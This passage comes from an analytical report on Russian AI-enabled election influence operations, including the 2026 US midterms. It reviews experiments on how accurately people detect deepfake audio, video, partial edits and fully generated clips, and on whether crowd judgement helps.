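MTAC published no viewing figures for the film. In August it judged that the group's AI work on the Olympics had little effect, but that judgment covered all of the work, not just the narration. The film is therefore weak evidence about AI voices. Its long, rambling script on an obscure subject could have put viewers off no matter who narrated it, and people had to seek out the Telegram channel that carried it.

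A cruder video about the same Olympics seems to have deceived more people. In November 2023 a Russian-language account on X posted a video that looked like a threat from the Grey Wolves, a Turkish ultranationalist organisation, and showed images of the 1972 attack on Israeli athletes in Munich. MTAC wrote that many people assumed it was authentic and that the Israeli Olympic Committee responded to it. MTAC could not say who made the video and did not mention any use of AI in it. Pro-Russian bot accounts promoted it heavily, and it appeared weeks after the Israel-Hamas war began, when such a threat would have seemed plausible.

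### Russian operations before the 2026 midterms

Evidence since 2024 shows more clearly what Russian operatives make than how many people see it. Microsoft's count of AI fakes for July 2025 combined those from several foreign adversaries, so it does not show how many came from Storm-1516 or Storm-1679.

Operatives used both older and newer methods before the US midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) described fabricated claims about Democratic candidates, AI-manipulated videos of celebrities and posts impersonating real news outlets. Researchers and lawmakers regarded these as familiar tactics. The fabricated claims resemble Storm-1516's work from 2024, and the celebrity videos and false news posts resemble Storm-1679's, but that is not enough to attribute them to either group. The return of AI-manipulated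 celebrity videos suggests that operatives still think they are worth making, perhaps because they work better than the Cruise film did, or merely because they have become cheaper to make.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said after a classified briefing that the Russians were "throwing everything out there" (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). If Himes is right, the mix of techniques is weak evidence of which ones the operatives consider most effective.

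Microsoft does not appear to have published an assessment of the 2026 midterms comparable to its five reports on 2024. The security company Check Point published a forecast of risks to the midterms, but it did not compare the reach of different fakes. According to Route Fifty's *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says* (2026), Check Point counted stolen passwords and newly registered election-related web domains, and mentioned cloned audio and deepfake video as tools attackers could use.

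Government attributions may also have become harder to get. In 2024, ODNI publicly blamed Russia for the claims about Walz within five days of the video appearing, which gave outsiders a way to check MTAC's judgement. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (July 2026) reported that the Trump administration had since dismantled centres that tracked foreign disinformation.

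## Experiments on detecting fake audio, fake video and partial edits

The election fakes differed in too many ways to show the effect of the medium alone, but experimenters can keep the words of a speech the same and change only its format. They usually measure detection accuracy, the share of all real and fake items that people classify correctly. A person who guesses at random will score about 50 per cent.

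### Audio against video

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could spot fakes among 32 speeches attributed to Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them invented. For the invented speeches, voice actors imitated the two men and software altered the lips in real footage to match. Participants received each speech in a random format, such as a transcript, an audio clip or a full video, and judged whether it was real. They knew that half were fake and learned the correct answer after each judgement.

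Groh and colleagues ran this experiment with 501 recruited participants and again with 41,313 volunteers who came across the website. In a later experiment, 1,006 recruited participants heard synthetic voices instead of actors, did not know how many speeches were fake and got no feedback. Detection accuracy in the three groups was as follows.

| Format | Recruited, actors' voices | Volunteers, actors' voices | Recruited, synthetic voices |
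|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 85–86% | 82–83% | 74% |

In the first group, participants made 19 mistakes per 100 audio clips and 14 or 15 per 100 videos, a gap of four or five. The gap was eight or nine among the volunteers and nine with the synthetic voices. These results agree with MTAC's claim that audio deceives better than video, but the difference is modest. Some of the mistakes were also real speeches that people took for fakes, and those mistakes wouldn't help a propagandist pass off a fake. In the experiment with synthetic voices, audio was significantly harder to judge than video for only 12 of the 32 speeches.

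A smaller experiment by Groh and colleagues gives MTAC's claim stronger support. Without mentioning fakes, they asked 200 people what came to mind after each item and counted how often anyone voiced suspicion. People did so for 32.4 per cent of fake videos and 6 per cent of real ones. For audio, the figures were 13.0 and 8.6 per cent, so listeners were hardly more suspicious of fake recordings than of real ones.

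These fakes were made with lip-altering software from 2023 or earlier, and viewers could use its flaws as clues. MTAC gave such flaws as one reason for fake audio's advantage over fake video, so that advantage should shrink as video improves. Synthetic voices were improving too. When Groh and colleagues replaced the actor's voice in the same fake videos with a synthetic one, the share that viewers caught fell from 83 to 72 per cent.

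Other early experiments had conflicting results. Groh and colleagues describe one by Barari and colleagues (2021), in which people told real from fake about equally well in video, audio and text. It used only six deepfakes, so one or two obvious ones could have hidden a difference. Groh and colleagues later found that viewers spotted two fakes of Trump from that set 97 per cent of the time. They also cite an experiment in which people found three false news stories more credible as videos than when they heard them read aloud, the reverse of MTAC's ranking.

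Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023), in *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, surveyed people in the United States, Germany and China in mid-2022. Accuracy on audio was 51 per cent in the United States, 59 per cent in Germany and 52 per cent in China. It was between 46 and 50 per cent for images of faces and between 51 and 55 per cent for news text. Audio was the least convincing kind of fake, although Frank and colleagues had expected it to be text. The German clips sounded more robotic than the others, which may explain the higher score there. They did not test video, so their results cannot show whether audio or video deceives people better.

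*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. According to the summary in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), overall accuracy was 55.5 per cent, and people did best on audio, at 62 per cent. This seems to contradict MTAC, but the papers used different fakes for each medium, and audio would look easy to detect if the fake voices were crude. The audio figure is also very uncertain, with an interval of 38 to 83 per cent based on eight results, according to the preprint, *As good as chance*.

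### What newer voice tools have changed

Most of those papers tested voices that are now out of date. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire. They played 304 listeners pairs of clips and asked whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners typically said yes about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for two different people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and correctly labelled 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices.

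Those clips averaged about five seconds, whereas the robocall lasted 40, and Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer clips more accurately. The speakers were also strangers to the listeners. But familiarity may help less than MTAC assumed. In their review of earlier work in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) report that Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a university professor whom their participants knew, and that the participants recognised the clone as fake only 37 per cent of the time.

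Müller and Choong repeated an online listening game from 2021 to measure how well people's detection of fake voices had held up. The new version had 1,768 players and fakes from 138 voice systems, up from 472 players and 13 systems. Players caught 71.2 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as the earlier 72.9 per cent. They caught about 75 per cent of fakes from older kinds of system but only 61.3 per cent of those from commercial services. The result for commercial services is very close to what Barrington and colleagues found with a different method. Both editions of the game showed hard fakes more often than easy ones, so players would probably have done somewhat better on a random selection.

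The larger change was in genuine recordings, which players correctly accepted 72.7 per cent of the time in 2021 and 64.1 per cent in the new game. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recorded speech. This would make fakes harder to spread, but it would also make it easier for a politician to dismiss a real recording. By contrast, listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) leaned towards calling cloned voices human, and under some conditions could not tell AI voices from real ones at all.

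These experiments show that commercial voice clones now fool people roughly four times in ten, even when people are listening for fakes. None tested the newest voices both alone and with equally new AI-generated video, so they do not establish that fake audio still fools people more often than fake video.

### Small edits against full generation

MTAC also rated AI-enhanced content above fully synthetic video. In an experiment with 206 participants, Groh and colleagues tested something close to one kind of AI-enhanced content, a false voice over authentic footage. They replaced the sound in real footage of Biden and Trump with an actor speaking the same words. Participants recognised the actor about 85 per cent of the time from the sound alone, but only about 75 per cent when they also saw the footage, so the real pictures evidently made the false voice more believable.

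However, the actors in that experiment repeated what the politicians had really said, so the lip movements fitted. A propagandist who fabricates a statement must alter the lips or choose footage that does not show the speaker's mouth. To test the second option, Gohsen and colleagues cloned the voices of four well-known newsreaders and played the clips to 30 people, first alone and then over news footage in which the reader was off screen. Accuracy rose from 68 per cent for sound alone to 75 per cent with the footage, the opposite of what one would expect from MTAC's claim.

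The result from Groh and colleagues deserves more weight because Gohsen and colleagues had a much smaller sample and showed each person only eight videos. They also always showed the videos last, after participants had judged 48 voice clips. They found no significant improvement with practice between the earlier rounds, but with only 30 people they could easily have missed one.

Edits within a recording may be even harder to notice. Gohsen and colleagues cite an experiment by Alali and Theodorakopoulos, who mixed real and fake speech in the same clip. Listeners identified these clips correctly only 16 per cent of the time, the lowest figure in the 12 voice studies that Gohsen and colleagues reviewed. Listeners could answer "real", "fake" or "partially fake", so random guessing would have scored about 33 per cent. A listener who called a mixed clip "fake" was presumably marked wrong, despite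 not being fooled in practice.

In *Unmasking Illusions*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024) showed 110 people 20 real videos of celebrities and 20 fakes, of which eight had a false picture, four a false voice and eight both. Overall accuracy was 65.6 per cent. They did not publish accuracy by type of fake, although their material would have allowed this fuller comparison. Viewers who suspected a video tended to blame the picture even when the sound was false, so they might miss a false voice over a real picture because they are checking the picture instead of the sound.

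None of these experiments included video that AI had made from scratch. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) compared three kinds of AI video that depend on real material to different degrees. They showed 36 short silent clips of natural scenery, historical scenes and film scenes to 87 people. Half of the clips were real. Average accuracy was 60 per cent. Viewers correctly identified 79 per cent of the clips in which AI had animated a still image, 49 per cent of those in which it had extended real video beyond the original frame, and only 43 per cent of those it had generated entirely from a written description.

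Viewers took 57 per cent of the fully generated clips for real, not far below the 64 per cent for real clips. MTAC's ranking implied that extended real footage would fool viewers much more often than full generation, but it fooled them slightly less often. The experiment cannot show that full generation is generally more deceptive, because Sarfraz and colleagues used a different AI model for each method. They made the fully generated clips from text with Google's Veo 3, a leading commercial model that did not exist when MTAC wrote its 2024 reports, and the others with models from Lightricks and Alibaba. They also tested only six clips per method, and the results varied widely by subject. Viewers caught 61 per cent of the extended scenery but only 32 per cent of the extended historical footage.

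The clips also had no sound, and viewers did not have to judge whether a particular politician had said something. A landscape or a crowd scene is easier to fake than a familiar face speaking for a minute. The result is therefore more relevant to invented scenes of war or disaster than to the deepfakes of Putin and Zelensky that MTAC had seen fail.

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, found a similar pattern with older tools. One group of students judged still images of faces, some of them generated entirely by AI. They were right 49 per cent of the time and recognised 31 per cent of the fakes. A second group judged videos of real people, some of which had been altered with software, for example by swapping the face. They were right 63 per cent of the time and recognised half of the fakes. But the second group may have done better because they saw videos, in which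 movement exposes flaws.

MTAC's judgement was reasonable for the full-video deepfakes of 2023 and early 2024. The newer results suggest that it reflected the limits of the tools at the time, and that the amount of AI in a fake is no longer a good predictor of how easily people will spot it.

### Crowds against individuals

MTAC also argued that crowds expose fakes in public. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested crowd judgement by playing real and AI-generated speech in English and Mandarin to 529 people. Those who heard one clip at a time recognised 73 per cent of the fakes and 68 per cent of the real clips.

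Mai and colleagues compared individual listeners with groups using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake clip is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and perfectly separating fake clips from real ones would score 100 per cent. Individual listeners scored about 74 per cent. When the researchers averaged all the listeners' ratings of each clip, weighted by how confident each listener was, the score rose to 95.5 per cent.

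Averaging works because listeners make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. If 11 people each judge clips correctly 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time.

Mai's listeners answered separately and had no stake in the sentences they heard. On social media, however, the second person to reply has usually seen the first reply, so a confident mistake can spread instead of cancelling out. People who follow the same politician may also share the same reasons for believing a fake.

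Pooling also fails when most people are wrong. Sarfraz and colleagues found that viewers were right about fully generated video only 43 per cent of the time on average. If 11 independent viewers each had that chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 32 per cent of the time. The real effect would depend on the clip, since nearly everybody may spot some fakes even when the average is 43 per cent.

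MTAC's argument, however, depended on one viewer alerting the rest rather than on averaging. Another part of the experiment by Mai and colleagues gives this some support. When listeners heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence together, they picked out the fake 86 per cent of the time. The task was easier partly because they knew one of the two was fake, but the result suggests that a commenter who posts a genuine recording for comparison could help others considerably.

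However, people can still misjudge videos after being told the correct answers. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 celebrity videos, told them the correct answer for each, and then had them judge the same videos again. Accuracy rose only from 63.3 to 68.0 per cent. Participants changed their answers in 28 per cent of cases, sometimes from right to wrong. They may have forgotten which video was which, as people scrolling through a feed also might.

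None of these experiments compared the same fake in a public feed and a private message. The closest to a private setting was an experiment by Prudký, Firc and Malinka (2023), which Hashmi and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper. Participants thought they were testing how easy voice messages were to use, and nobody reacted when some of the messages were fake. Unwarned listeners can therefore easily miss a synthetic voice, but the experiment had no public version for comparison, so it is not clear whether privacy was the reason.

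"Private" in Microsoft's blog post can also refer to a conversation that supposedly took place behind closed doors. The real video that Groh and colleagues' participants most often mistook for a fake showed Barack Obama talking to Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, near a microphone that neither man realised was on. This is only one clip, but it does not support the idea that people readily believe an apparently leaked conversation.

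### What detection tests leave out

Participants in nearly all of these experiments knew they were looking for fakes, and often half of the material was fake. The proportion may matter less than one would expect. Groh and colleagues made either 20 or 80 per cent of the speeches fake and found no significant difference in overall accuracy. Asking people about authenticity seems to matter more, since most of those who were not asked never mentioned it, even after watching a fake video.

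Extra preparation adds little once people know to listen for fakes. Mai and colleagues played some listeners five examples of fake speech beforehand, which raised their scores by about four percentage points. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make listeners better at identifying those voices.

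Many of the voice tests also used neutral sentences, so they didn't test whether political loyalties might lead someone to accept or reject a recording. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment by Watson and colleagues in which students' answers varied when the clips had political content. Gohsen and colleagues report that more of the students called a clip fake if it mentioned a political candidate.

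Whether people detect a fake also doesn't determine whether its message influences them. Groh and colleagues review several experiments that measured persuasion or memory instead of detection. A deepfake of a Dutch politician was no more persuasive than the same words in writing. People who watched deepfakes of politicians were no more likely to report false memories than people who read the same false news. After a deepfake of Obama, viewers were more likely to feel uncertain than to be misled. These results suggest that a fake's influence comes mostly from the false claim itself, which fits the success of staged videos and forged news stories that used no AI.

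Few experiments have measured sharing, although sharing is closer than detection to what MTAC counted. A 2024 paper by Hashmi and colleagues cites one experiment which found that people were more vulnerable to video deepfakes, and more likely to share them, than audio deepfakes or fakes made with basic editing tools. This contradicts MTAC's ranking of audio above video and its finding that simple forgeries spread furthest. But the experiment measured what individuals were inclined to share, whereas the Slovak recording and the Walz video reached much of their audience through a few accounts with large followings.
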